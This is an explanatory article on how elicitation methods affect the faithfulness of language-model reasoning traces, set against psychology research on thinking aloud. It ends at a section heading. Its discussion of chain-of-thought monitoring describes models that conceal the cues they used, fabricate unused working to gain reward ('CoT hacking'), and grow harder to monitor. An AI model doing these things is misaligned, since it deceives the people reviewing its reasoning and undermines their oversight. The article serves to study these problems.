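# How Prompting, Steering, Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning Affect the Faithfulness of Reasoning Traces

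## Reasoning traces and the four ways of producing them

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a large language model writes between a question and its final answer. It can be two lines of arithmetic or tens of thousands of words. Most traces read like the notes of a person working a problem out, and on hard multi-step problems a model that writes one usually does better than a model that answers at once. But a text can help, and read well, without reflecting the computation that produced the answer. How well it does reflect that computation is its faithfulness. (Psychologists ask much the same about people who think aloud while they work.)

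Four methods can make a model write a reasoning trace: prompting, editing the model's internal activations, fine-tuning on examples, and reinforcement learning. Elicitation is the general term for all four. Whether elicitation affects faithfulness matters because people read traces to learn why a model acted. Developers typically have one frontier model review another's actions and reasoning text, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute. A trace that omits the real reason for an action makes that review less effective.

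*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses an arithmetic problem to illustrate what a trace can do. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, and the model must say how many it has now. When the model answered directly, it gave 27. When it produced a trace, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

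### How a written step becomes working memory

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One run of the model takes all the text so far and yields a probability for every possible next token. A sampling program picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$$

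where $S_0$ is the user's question, $\mathcal{M}$ is one run of the model together with the sampling, and $\oplus$ means appending.

Within a run, the text passes up through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new lists of numbers, called activations, from the lists below it, and the model's weights determine how. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Because the stack has a limited number of layers, one run can perform only so many operations in sequence. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, a result from a high layer can return to the bottom of the stack only if the model writes it down. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, infer that any long enough chain of serial steps must pass through the written text at some point. Once the model has written "23 − 20 = 3", for example, the next run can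 use the 3 as input.

Levy and colleagues compare the model to a solver at a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word in each interval. Such a solver would write down the 3 but would have no reason to write down how they subtracted 20 from 23. The comparison is slightly too strict, because software that runs transformers caches the activations of earlier tokens, and later runs read them. Levy and colleagues point out that the cache holds nothing the model could not recompute from the text, but the model can still use unwritten work from one token when it processes the next, within the limit set by its number of layers.

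Wei and colleagues ran two controls that bear on whether the content of a trace matters. In one, the models replaced the steps with a row of dots as long as the equation the problem called for. In the other, they wrote the steps after the answer, too late to use them in reaching it. Accuracy in both cases was about the same as with no trace, so neither extra tokens alone nor steps written after the answer helped those models.

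Much of the computation still stays in the activations. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two parallel paths inside the company's model Claude as it added 36 and 59, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other determining its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, Claude described carrying the 1. Claude gave that explanation after the answer, so it was not a trace, but a trace can also fail to show how the model computed a step. For example, "23 − 20 = 3" gives the result of a subtraction but not the method the model used.

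Nothing in the loop forces a token to have its ordinary meaning, either. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that adds 10 to each intermediate number when writing it and subtracts 10 when reading it back. A model using this code could write 13 instead of 3 for the leftover apples and still answer 9. Korbak and colleagues think this is unlikely by default, because models learn from human text and tend to use words as people do, but they expect some kinds of training to weaken that tendency.

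They also note that a model may write out its reasoning because it needs to or merely because it tends to. The need shrinks as models improve. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model in the tests managed problems of about 6 minutes, as the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better base models and some architecture changes both increase this ability. A model that strong can solve the apples problem without a trace, so if it writes one anyway, the reason lies in how it came to write traces.

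### What each method changes

Researchers had models write intermediate steps before the term "chain-of-thought prompting" existed. Wei and colleagues cite work from 2017 that trained a model from scratch to write its steps in ordinary language, and work from 2021 that fine-tuned an existing model to do the same. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) adds the "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues, who tried both fine-tuning and examples in the prompt, mainly on computer programs. Wei and colleagues then showed that a prompt could be enough without fine-tuning. Given eight worked examples, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM set a record on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Models far below 100 billion parameters gained nothing, and often wrote steps that were fluent but made no sense.

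Prompting changes only the input. A user can put a worked example before the apples problem, such as a solved sum about tennis balls, or can leave out examples and add "Let's think step by step", a phrase Kojima and colleagues introduced in 2022. The model then continues in the same style, imitating any example in the prompt and the many worked solutions in its training data. Prompting involves no reward.

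Steering changes the activations. The experimenter adds a chosen vector, a list of numbers, to the activations of one layer while the model runs, and leaves the weights as they are. Zhang and Viteri (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models*, built theirs from about 300 questions. They gave each question $q$ to the model twice, once with an instruction to think step by step and once with an instruction to answer immediately, and took the average difference:

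$$\mathbf{v} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathbf{a}_t(q_{\text{steps}})\big] - \mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathbf{a}_t(q_{\text{direct}})\big]\Big]$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$ in the chosen layer. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, they either added $20\mathbf{v}$ once, at layer 16, while the model read the question, or added $\mathbf{v}$ at layer 13 for every token it wrote. Given only the apples question, the steered model should start listing steps as if the instruction were there. A vector made this way reproduces the average effect of a prompt, so it would be surprising if steered and prompted traces were very different.

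Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights so that each token of a written solution to the apples question becomes more probable given the question and the tokens before it. If the solution contains "23 − 20 = 3", training makes that line more probable whether or not the model itself computes 3 on the way to 9. When another model, usually a stronger one, writes the solutions, the procedure is called distillation. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) fine-tuned several smaller models on long traces from its R1 model.

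Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but it needs no example solution. The model makes its own attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In the outcome-based form, the reward depends on whether the final answer is right, and often on format, and ignores the content of the trace. DeepSeek-AI trained a model called R1-Zero like this. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and each attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ received a score relative to the group:

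$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at the apples problem end in 9 and earn a reward of 1, and the other 12 earn 0. (A second reward, for placing the reasoning between set markers, cancels out if every attempt uses them.) The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, which gives the right attempts a score of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training then makes the 4 right attempts more likely and the 12 wrong ones less likely. The reward doesn't depend on the content of the trace, but training still changes the trace because the score applies to the whole attempt. In a right attempt, both the line that does the subtraction and a "let me double-check" that contributes nothing become more likely.

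### Why pure types are rare

Almost every model that people use has gone through several of these methods. In pretraining, the model learns to predict huge amounts of mostly human text, including worked solutions, and the result is the base model. A chat model then goes through fine-tuning and usually reinforcement learning on human preferences before any user types a prompt. As a result, in one of Zhang and Viteri's examples, Mistral 7B Instruct already wrote out numbered steps for a word problem about basketball teams before any steering. The steering vector made this existing trace fuller and the answer correct.

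R1-Zero comes closer than most models to being produced by reinforcement learning alone, since DeepSeek-AI started directly from a base model. But every training question was placed in a template that asked for reasoning first and an answer second, which is a prompt. The released R1 went through fine-tuning on thousands of conversational traces, then reinforcement learning, then more fine-tuning on selected outputs, then reinforcement learning again. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) combines two of these methods by using reinforcement learning to train steering vectors. The last-layer vector mostly makes the model more likely to begin with a word such as "To" or "Step".

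Knowing that a model was trained with reinforcement learning (RL) is not enough to tell whether anyone graded its trace. DeepSeek-AI rewarded R1's traces for staying in one language, and its harmlessness score covered the reasoning as well as the answer. Both are trace rewards, training signals that depend on the trace's content. Several researchers contrast prompted and RL-trained traces in a way that may fit some models but does not fit R1 well. Korbak and colleagues argue that a chat model's prompted trace faces the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output, whereas outcome-based RL shapes a trace only through its contribution to the answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) likewise describes the trace of an RL-trained model as a private space.

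### Faithfulness, reliance and disclosure

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the process behind the model's output, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. Both properties are distinct from correctness. For example, a model that remembers the apple puzzle from its training data might write 23 − 20 = 3, 3 + 6 = 9. Every line is correct and plausible, but the trace is unfaithful because these steps played no part in producing the answer. Another model might overlook the 20 apples used for lunch, write 23 + 6 = 29 and answer 29. If the model did reach its answer this way, the trace is faithful even though the answer is wrong.

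Readers therefore cannot judge a trace's faithfulness by how sensible it looks. Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement from the evaluation entirely, arguing that people who could see whether an explanation matched the model's process would not need the explanation. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces that had led to right answers and found the logic sound in all but two. This is good evidence that the traces were correct, but they left open what computation produced the answers. Anthropic's researchers could say more because they looked at activations. They found the intermediate step from Claude's trace inside the model when it worked out a problem involving the square root of 0.64, but no sign of any such calculation when it claimed to have computed the cosine of a large number.

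Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation shorter than the computation must leave something out. A trace can fall short in reliance or in disclosure. Reliance is whether the answer depends on the trace, which can be tested by cutting or altering the text and checking whether the answer changes. Disclosure is whether the trace mentions the factors that changed the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) makes a similar distinction between whether the answer needs the trace and whether the trace captures everything in the prompt that bears on the answer.

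Suppose that someone adds a remark to the apples question: a professor thinks the answer is 29. Without the remark, the model answers 9. Here is an invented trace that has reliance and lacks disclosure:

> The 20 apples for lunch came from a separate delivery, so the cafeteria still has its 23. 23 + 6 = 29.

Delete this text and the model answers 9, even with the professor's remark still in the prompt. Change the 6 to a 12 and it answers 35. The answer plainly depends on the trace. But there was no separate delivery. The remark bent the steps towards 29, and the trace never mentions it. An invented trace with the opposite fault would be:

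> The professor thinks it is 29, and I'll go with that. 20 go out, 6 come in, fine.

This trace gives the true cause of the model's answer. But the model answers 29 whether it is given the whole trace, half of it or none, so the trace did not affect the answer.

Real models show both patterns. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) planted such cues in multiple-choice questions and measured the probability of the model's final answer after each step of the trace. In some distilled models, the trace led step by step to the suggested option without acknowledging the cue. In QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, the suggested option was already highly probable before the trace began and stayed so, even when the trace acknowledged the cue's influence. Changing the elicitation method could therefore raise reliance while lowering disclosure,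 and a single faithfulness score would hide this.

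## What experiments on thinking aloud found

Psychologists debated how far to trust people's reports of their own thinking long before language models existed. An experimenter can study how people solve a puzzle by having them talk while they solve it. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, call such a report reactive if producing it changes the process it describes, and nonveridical if it leaves out thoughts the person had or includes thoughts the person never had. They consider invented thoughts more serious than omitted ones, because anyone who analyses the report will treat the invented thoughts as real.

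Veridicality in a person is close to disclosure in a model, but veridicality covers every thought, not only the influences on the answer. Reactivity has no counterpart among the terms introduced so far. Most experiments on thinking aloud measure reactivity, because detecting it requires only a comparison group that works in silence. Veridicality is much harder to measure, because nobody has a perfect record of a person's thoughts to compare with the report.

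### Reports about the causes of a choice

The best-known criticism of verbal reports is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, interviewers in a shop laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

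In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". They were then asked to name a detergent, among other things, and those who had learned that pair were more likely to name Tide. Across eight such cues, the pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said Tide was the best-known brand, or their mother used it, or they liked the box. When the experimenters asked whether the pairs might have affected their answers, about a third of the students said yes, but these reports didn't match the pairs' actual influence. For some target words nobody reported an influence, and for others the number of students who reported one was more than twice the number probably affected.

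People also cited influences that had no detectable effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave students a harrowing scene from a John Updike novel, with or without a passage describing a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moved the readers were, but 86% of those who had read it said it had made the scene more moving.

Nisbett and Wilson described several of the experiments to people who had not taken part and asked them what would influence a person in that situation. Their guesses closely resembled the participants' mistaken reports. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were using everyday theories about cause and effect. On this view, people report a cause correctly when the real cause is also an obvious one, so a correct report does not prove that they observed anything in their own minds.

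Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge limits to their studies. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they were bad at predicting which factors would matter. Some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. The researchers also always asked about the response after it was made, if only seconds later, so the results don't show what people could have reported while choosing.

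### Voicing a thought and explaining it

Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* with a theory of when to trust verbal reports, which they expanded into a book in 1984 and revised in 1993. They assume that people can report only what they are attending to, or what they attended to earlier and can still retrieve. Attended information sits in short-term memory, which holds a handful of items. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head will at various moments hold the 7, the carried 3 and the partial product 315, and can say so. Someone who adds 3 and 4 recalls 7 without any intermediate result entering short-term memory, so they have nothing more to report.

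Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalization by how much work lies between the thought and the words:

- **Level 1:** the thought is already in words, and the person says it aloud. The numbers in a mental multiplication are an example.
- **Level 2:** the thought is in some other form, such as an image of a puzzle piece, and the person has to find words for it.
- **Level 3:** the person has to select thoughts of a certain kind, or produce information they would not otherwise have attended to. Giving a reason for every move is the usual example.

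The theory predicts different effects because each new thought starts from the contents of short-term memory. Saying "315" aloud adds nothing to those contents, so the next step should be the same as in silence. Finding words for an image takes time and may leave gaps in the report, but it should not change the order of the thoughts. A person who has to give a reason for a move, however, may have made the move without one. They then have to come up with a reason, which enters short-term memory and can affect the next move.

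Several experiments fit these predictions. Ericsson and Simon describe one by Karpf, who gave people pairs of letters that differed in size, colour and other features, and had them work out which feature mattered. Forty people who thought aloud solved as many problems as twenty who worked silently, but took about 50% longer. Gagné and Smith used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks from peg to peg. People who had to state a reason for each move found shorter solutions, and later did better on a harder version. Wilder and Harvey then had some people state their reasons aloud and others silently. Both groups needed fewer moves than a control group, and they did not differ from each other. So the improvement came from finding reasons, and saying them aloud had no detectable further effect.

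But explaining doesn't always change performance. Brehmer asked people to predict a number from the length of a line and had some of them describe their rule after each prediction. This made their predictions neither better nor worse. Ericsson and Simon suggest that these people were already working out the rule consciously, so describing it required no new thinking. This is plausible, but it shows how flexible the theory is. Its predictions depend on what people attend to when silent, and Ericsson and Simon propose using the effects of verbalization as evidence of what that is, which they admit is "something of a bootstrap operation". So an effect that the theory rules out is more informative than another result it can accommodate.

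They answer Nisbett and Wilson by arguing that most of the reports in question were never likely to be accurate. Participants had to report after a delay, generalise over many trials, or say how they would have behaved under other conditions. Many of the experiments also compared groups. A participant who saw only one version of the materials cannot remember why they behaved differently from people who saw another version, because they never made that comparison. Reports made at the time were much more accurate. In a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, participants stated a rule on each trial and put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

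The two sides disagree about an experiment Maier ran in 1931. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds they tied a weight to a cord and made a pendulum, yet fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described the solution as coming in more than one step did report the hint. They suggest that for the others, the hint led to the idea so quickly that it left no trace in memory. But Maier had also shown some people a useless hint first, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had helped. Forgetting alone doesn't explain this result, because these people named the wrong cause.

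The two positions are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they plan, and often the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon also accept that people asked why they did something may make up an answer. In practice, reports of what someone is thinking at the moment deserve more trust than explanations of what caused a choice.

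### Comparisons with people working in silence

The largest test of the theory is a meta-analysis that Fox, Ericsson and Best published in 2011. It covered 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people talking while they worked with people doing the same task silently. For plain thinking aloud, the correlation between talking and performance was r = −.03, which is too small to distinguish from zero and accounts for about a tenth of one percent of the variation in scores. Instructions to describe or explain one's thoughts raised performance above that of the silent groups. Talking of any kind tended to slow people down. In *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, Double and Birney (2019) interpret the result as good evidence that thinking aloud is usually harmless unless the instructions demand extra information, though they caution that this may depend on the task.

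An average effect near zero can come from larger effects that cancel out, as well as from small ones, and Russo and colleagues had already found a case where larger effects cancelled. They gave 24 students four tasks: adding three three-digit numbers, solving anagrams, choosing the better of two gambles, and completing visual patterns from Raven's matrices, a common test of reasoning. Each student did each task under a different condition, including working silently and thinking aloud. Thinking aloud raised accuracy on the gambles by 20 percentage points, lowered it on the additions by 14, and made no reliable difference on the other two. Across all four tasks, students were about equally accurate whether they thought aloud or worked silently.

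The theory can explain the harm to addition, since Ericsson and Simon had warned in their 1984 book that talking might disrupt tasks that already fill short-term memory. It has more trouble explaining the result for the gambles. A typical problem offered a 32% chance of $6.90 or a 54% chance of $4.30, and the student had to pick the one with the higher expected payoff, which was the second ($2.32 against $2.21). This takes mental multiplication with numbers that are easy to say, and the instructions asked students for their thoughts, not their reasons, so according to the theory talking should have changed only how long the task took. Thinking aloud about Raven's matrices requires people to put pictures into words, yet Russo and colleagues found no reliable change in accuracy or speed on them.

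Russo and colleagues offer four possible causes of these effects, though they call their matching of causes to tasks speculative. Talking may compete with the task for mental resources. Hearing one's own voice may help one remember partial results. Talking may help people notice better strategies over repeated trials. Or people may try harder when someone will hear their mistakes, which could explain the result on the gambles, where it is tempting to skip the tedious multiplication and guess. The sample was small, with six students for each combination of task and condition, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain. Their advice doesn't depend on those sizes, however. They recommend that experimenters stop relying on the theory to predict when talking is harmless, and add a silent control group each time.

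Thinking aloud can improve older people's scores on Raven's matrices. A blog post, *Thinking Aloud Can Make You Smarter* (2010), quotes the results of Fox and Charness, who compared 30 younger and 31 older adults. The only scores it improved were the older group's on the matrices. A second experiment, with 30 people whose average age was 73, also found an improvement only on the matrices. The gains were 0.73 and 0.92 standard deviations, or about eleven IQ points. Double and Birney recount that Fox and Charness tested whether talking helped older people ignore irrelevant information and found no sign of it. The cause is still unknown, and the instructions don't explain the gains because they asked only for thoughts.

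Another exception concerns insight problems, in which the answer tends to come all at once. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks reported in 1993 that people who voiced their thoughts solved fewer of these problems, but did no worse on problems that can be solved step by step. Ericsson (2002) defended the theory against this kind of finding, known as verbal overshadowing, by distinguishing free expression of thoughts from the procedures that produce the effect. His defence works well for experiments in which people must describe a face in detail before trying to recognise it, but it is less clear that it works for insight problems. *Tell Us What You Really Think*, a 2023 think-aloud study of a reasoning test, nevertheless argues that asking people to voice their thoughts without justifying them largely avoids the interference.

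Findings from second-language research are similarly uneven. Bowles published a meta-analysis of the field's studies in 2010, and a more recent paper, *Comparing Eye-Tracking and Verbal Reports in L2 Reading Process Research*, repeats the field's judgement that reactivity depends on many variables. Godfroid and Spino (2015), in *Reconceptualizing Reactivity of Think-Alouds and Eye Tracking*, make a statistical criticism that applies well beyond language learning. An ordinary significance test may find no difference between two groups only because the study was too small. Showing that thinking aloud is harmless requires an equivalence test, which checks whether any effect is smaller than a chosen amount. They compared 28 learners of English who thought aloud while reading with 46 who read silently. The two groups understood the texts equally well, but those who thought aloud recognised slightly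 more of the new words afterwards.

Small changes in wording can also affect how people perform. Double and Birney had earlier asked people to rate their confidence after each item of Raven's matrices. Doing so helped people who were already sure of their reasoning ability and hurt people who were not. In another of the experiments they review, replacing the word "confident" with "likely" weakened the effect. Rating one's confidence is different from thinking aloud, but the wording of an instruction to think aloud may also suggest things the experimenter didn't intend.

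In *The Effects of Thinking Aloud on Participants during Search and Sensemaking*, Choi and Arguello (2026) asked participants how thinking aloud had affected them. Forty-four people spent half an hour searching online and taking notes about how gut bacteria affect health, while a moderator only reminded them to keep talking. Afterwards they described 21 effects, 14 good and 7 bad. Some said that talking kept them focused, and others that it broke their concentration. One said they took the research more seriously to avoid sounding stupid. There was no silent group, so nobody knows whether these effects were real. Participants also had to say how talking changed their approach, which is the kind of causal question that Nisbett and Wilson's participants answered badly.

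### What an unchanged score leaves open

Even if every experiment had found that people who think aloud perform exactly like people who don't, their reports could still contain almost no information. A person who mutters "hm" and "let's see" throughout a puzzle will probably solve it as well as they would in silence. Ericsson and Simon found many similar reports in studies of mechanical puzzles, where people swore or encouraged themselves but said almost nothing about what their hands were doing.

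Their theory predicts incomplete reports. Some information never reaches short-term memory, such as the features by which one recognises a face or the steps of a well-practised skill. Some reaches it but is not reported, because people under a heavy mental load tend to fall silent, and some is forgotten before the experimenter asks. Rees and Israel gave people a long series of anagrams that all had the same scrambling pattern. When an anagram had more than one solution, people chose the one that fitted the pattern but did not report noticing it. Asking them to think aloud would probably not have revealed the pattern's influence, because on Ericsson and Simon's account it worked through a process too automatic to leave intermediate results. The same is probably true of the shoppers. If they had thought aloud, they would most likely have compared the knit and sheerness of the stockings, chosen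 the pair on the right just as often, and never mentioned its position.

Timothy Wilson, who had written the 1977 paper with Nisbett, treated completeness and validity as separate questions in a 1994 article, *The Proper Protocol*. The distinction matters because the meta-analysis supports only the claim that thinking aloud doesn't alter performance, but researchers who cite it can easily go on to conclude that thinking aloud reveals how people perform.

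A report can also change the process and still describe the changed process well. A person who must justify each move in the Tower of Hanoi may plan more than usual and then report that planning accurately. Such a report is of little use to a psychologist who wants to know how people normally solve the puzzle, so Russo and colleagues see little point in checking veridicality once a report has proved reactive. But the report may be exactly what someone supervising that person needs, if the person will always have to justify their moves.

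Reports made afterwards also have problems. Russo and colleagues had students solve problems silently and recall their thoughts immediately after each one. When the students could see only their answer, they made 74% fewer statements about Raven's matrices than people who had talked while working. When they could see the original addition problem, they made 13.3 statements per problem, compared with 10.1 for people who had talked while adding. Some of the extra statements may be thoughts that the talkers had left unsaid, but Russo and colleagues suspect that people who could see the problem partly solved it again and reported that.

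### The same design applied to models

The conditions in these experiments have rough counterparts for a language model, shown here with the apples problem:

| Condition for people | Counterpart for a model | Instruction for the apples problem |
|---|---|---|
| Work in silence | Answer with no trace | "Give only the number." |
| Think aloud | Write a trace, with no demands on its content | "Think step by step, then answer." |
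| Explain each step | Write a trace that must contain reasons | "Justify every step and list whatever influenced you." |
| Report afterwards | Answer first and explain later | "How did you get 9?" |

Comparing accuracy with and without a trace measures reactivity. Comparing a plain trace with one that must contain reasons shows whether requiring reasons changes the answer. A model's later explanation differs from its trace, just as a person's report afterwards differs from thinking aloud. Claude gave its mistaken account of carrying the 1 after it had answered, and Nisbett and Wilson's observers would probably also have guessed that it carried the 1. A model trained on human text has seen many explanations of that kind and can produce another without access to its own activations.

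In some ways models make better subjects than people. Once a person has solved an anagram, solving it again is a different task, so experimenters must compare different people or different anagrams. They can run a model with the same weights on the same question under every condition, as often as they like. They can also cut or rewrite the trace partway through and record the activations. Russo and colleagues regretted that no perfectly valid and detailed record of human thought existed. A model's activations are a complete record of its computation, although researchers can so far interpret only parts of it.

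It is harder to say which part of that computation a trace could be expected to report. In Ericsson and Simon's account, people can report a carried digit but not how they recognize a face, because only the digit passes through attention and short-term memory. Nobody has established a similar boundary inside a language model. Claude's two parallel paths for addition somewhat resemble an automatic skill in a person, but the resemblance doesn't establish such a boundary. Without one, there is no principled way to tell whether an instruction leads the model to voice something it already represents in a reportable form or to construct something new. Even "Think step by step" calls for a particular form, and the model may have to produce steps that it would not otherwise have computed.

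Ericsson and Simon's point about group comparisons applies to models almost unchanged. In the example of the professor's remark, the experimenter can compare the model's answers with and without the remark, but a single run contains no information about what the model would have answered otherwise. A reader can reasonably expect the trace to mention the remark if the model used it as a reason, because that happened within the run, but not to state that the remark changed the answer from 9 to 29.

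The most important difference is that a trace is an input to the model's later computation. People who work silently can still talk to themselves in their heads, and in Ericsson and Simon's theory speaking aloud only voices what was going on anyway. A model told to give only the number loses the text in which it would have stored the leftover 3, so the silent condition removes part of the thinking as well as the report. Asking people to think aloud barely changes their accuracy, while in Wei and colleagues' experiments large models correctly answered questions with traces that they got wrong without them. That is extreme reactivity by the standards of human research, but it doesn't count against the trace, because the trace was part of how the model got the answer. The nearest human parallel is probably someone doing long multiplication on paper. Taking away the pencil would show how much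 the writing helps, but very little about whether the written working accurately reflects how the person got the answer.

This changes how to interpret a result of no difference. If people perform equally well with and without talking, a psychologist can hope that the talk accompanied their normal thinking. But a model that performs equally well with and without a trace may not have needed the trace or used it to reach its answer. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the trace went unused, since a model can reach the same answer in one way when it writes and in another when it doesn't. Finding out requires testing whether the model relies on the trace. Research on people has no good equivalent, because an experimenter can't replace one thought in someone's head with another. To study the effect of the instruction itself, it is also better to let the model write in every condition and vary only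 what it has to write.

The human experiments offer even less guidance on training. Russo and colleagues gave their students one practice session in reporting before the experiment, and could reasonably assume that the students still added numbers the same way afterwards. But fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the weights that a model uses both to solve problems and to write about them. A model trained on traces may therefore answer differently even when it writes no trace, so the original model is no longer a proper silent control for it. An experiment that compares elicitation methods needs a silent condition for each trained model as well as for the original. Even then, a trained model may disclose more either because it got better at reporting or because it now solves the problem by steps that are easier to report.

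## Four answers to the question

Experiments on people who think aloud reveal little about what training does to a model's traces. Language model researchers have therefore argued from how each kind of training works, and have reached four answers. The first is that reinforcement learning makes traces more faithful. The second is that post-training makes them less faithful. The third is that the method matters little compared with the task and the base model. The fourth is that the question has no single answer. Few people hold any of these without qualification, and several papers contain evidence for an answer that their authors do not give.

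### Outcome-based training as a private workspace

The case for reinforcement learning comes mainly from OpenAI's December 2025 work on monitorability, meaning how well an observer can predict properties of a model's behaviour. When a user asks a chat model to think step by step, the trace is part of the reply, so it has to be as helpful and harmless as any other reply. If the apples question comes with the remark that a professor thinks the answer is 29, a chat model that has learned not to flatter people has some reason to leave out "I'll just go with the professor", because a person grading the reply would probably mark it down. In outcome-based training nobody grades that sentence, so the model doesn't have this reason to omit it. OpenAI compares the trace to a person's private thoughts, which nobody can punish as "thought crimes".

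Korbak and colleagues make the same point by comparing the trace to activations. They infer that a trace can contain things the reward would penalise in an output, such as an intention to misbehave.

OpenAI's other reason is that training searches for useful traces, since it makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the training similarly in *An Alien Mind*. He recalls early results from 2023 as a sign that pretrained models could learn to "form their own chains of thought".

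The search for useful traces is a good reason to expect models to rely on them. The absence of punishment is a weaker reason to expect models to disclose what influenced them, because the reward doesn't encourage admissions either. If the professor had said 9, a model that copied the answer would earn the full reward whether it admitted copying or wrote out a subtraction it never used. The argument also has to assume that models tend to write down what influences them unless something discourages it. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity to think out loud, and they don't consider it robust.

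OpenAI also lists ways reinforcement learning could do harm. Limits on length encourage a model to reason less. A model may learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in low-reward answers, even if nobody grades the thoughts. Random noise in training may make the trace drift. Korbak and colleagues add that largely the same weights produce both the trace and the reply, so training the model to give replies that people like may change the trace too.

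OpenAI's later publications are less optimistic. In November 2026 the company reported that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase a model's control over its trace, and it expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. According to OpenAI documentation quoted in a blog post, *astra is hard to monitor*, GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than earlier models. Neither finding refutes the private-workspace argument, since a more capable base model could cause the decline by itself, but they make it risky to cite the 2025 argument as OpenAI's current forecast.

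### Training that rewards how reasoning looks

OpenAI's complaint about prompted chat models is about the training they had before they were prompted. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) develops that complaint in detail. It studies preference training, in which a model learns to write the responses that people prefer. A second model, called a reward model, usually scores the responses in place of people. It receives only the prompt and the response, so, like a human judge, it can't check whether the explanation matches the process that produced the answer.

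Ferreira and colleagues describe a situation in which this blindness does damage. The reward favours a particular answer, the prompt contains a cue that makes the answer easy to find, and an instruction forbids using the cue. In one set-up, the prompt includes a "math book" of solved problems, including the one the model has to solve, and tells the model not to look at the solutions. Correct responses score lower if they mention looking. The easiest way to get a high score is therefore to copy the solution and present working that played no part in finding the answer. Ferreira and colleagues call this "CoT hacking" (CoT stands for chain of thought).

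This argument is convincing but narrow, because it predicts less disclosure only when the model has used something it was supposed to ignore. If the prompt contains no forbidden cue, an honest explanation may score just as well as a dishonest one. Ferreira and colleagues also don't think that preference training has to have this effect. They propose giving the reward model information about whether the answer changes when the cue is absent, so that it can penalise responses that use the cue without disclosing it.

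The broader claim is that all training after pretraining, including fine-tuning on examples, weakens the link between trace and answer. Fine-tuning trains a model only to match the words of a worked solution, so the model may still compute the answer some other way. In distillation, a teacher model writes the solution, so the words at best describe how the teacher got the answer, not how the student does.

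However, there is an equally good argument that imitation might raise the student's reliance on the steps it has written. The 9 is easier to predict from "3 + 6 =" than from the question alone, so the same training also pushes the student to use those steps. Imitation would teach disclosure only if the examples themselves mention what influenced the answer.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, provide the most direct evidence for the broader claim. Their ideal is a causal chain in which the instruction affects the answer only through the trace. They found that worked examples in the prompt brought models closer to this ideal, while fine-tuning and preference training weakened the trace's effect on the answer. They suggest that fine-tuning introduces spurious associations between instruction and answer, but they do not argue that training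 rewards how reasoning looks.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that distilled models relied on their traces more than the other models they tested, which is harder to reconcile with the broader claim. They suggest that one reason may be that these models had no preference training and so were under less pressure to write traces that people like. If they are right, preference training is to blame for unfaithful traces, rather than imitation. That would remove most of the disagreement with OpenAI, which also blames the pressure to look good.

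### What the task requires and the base model can do

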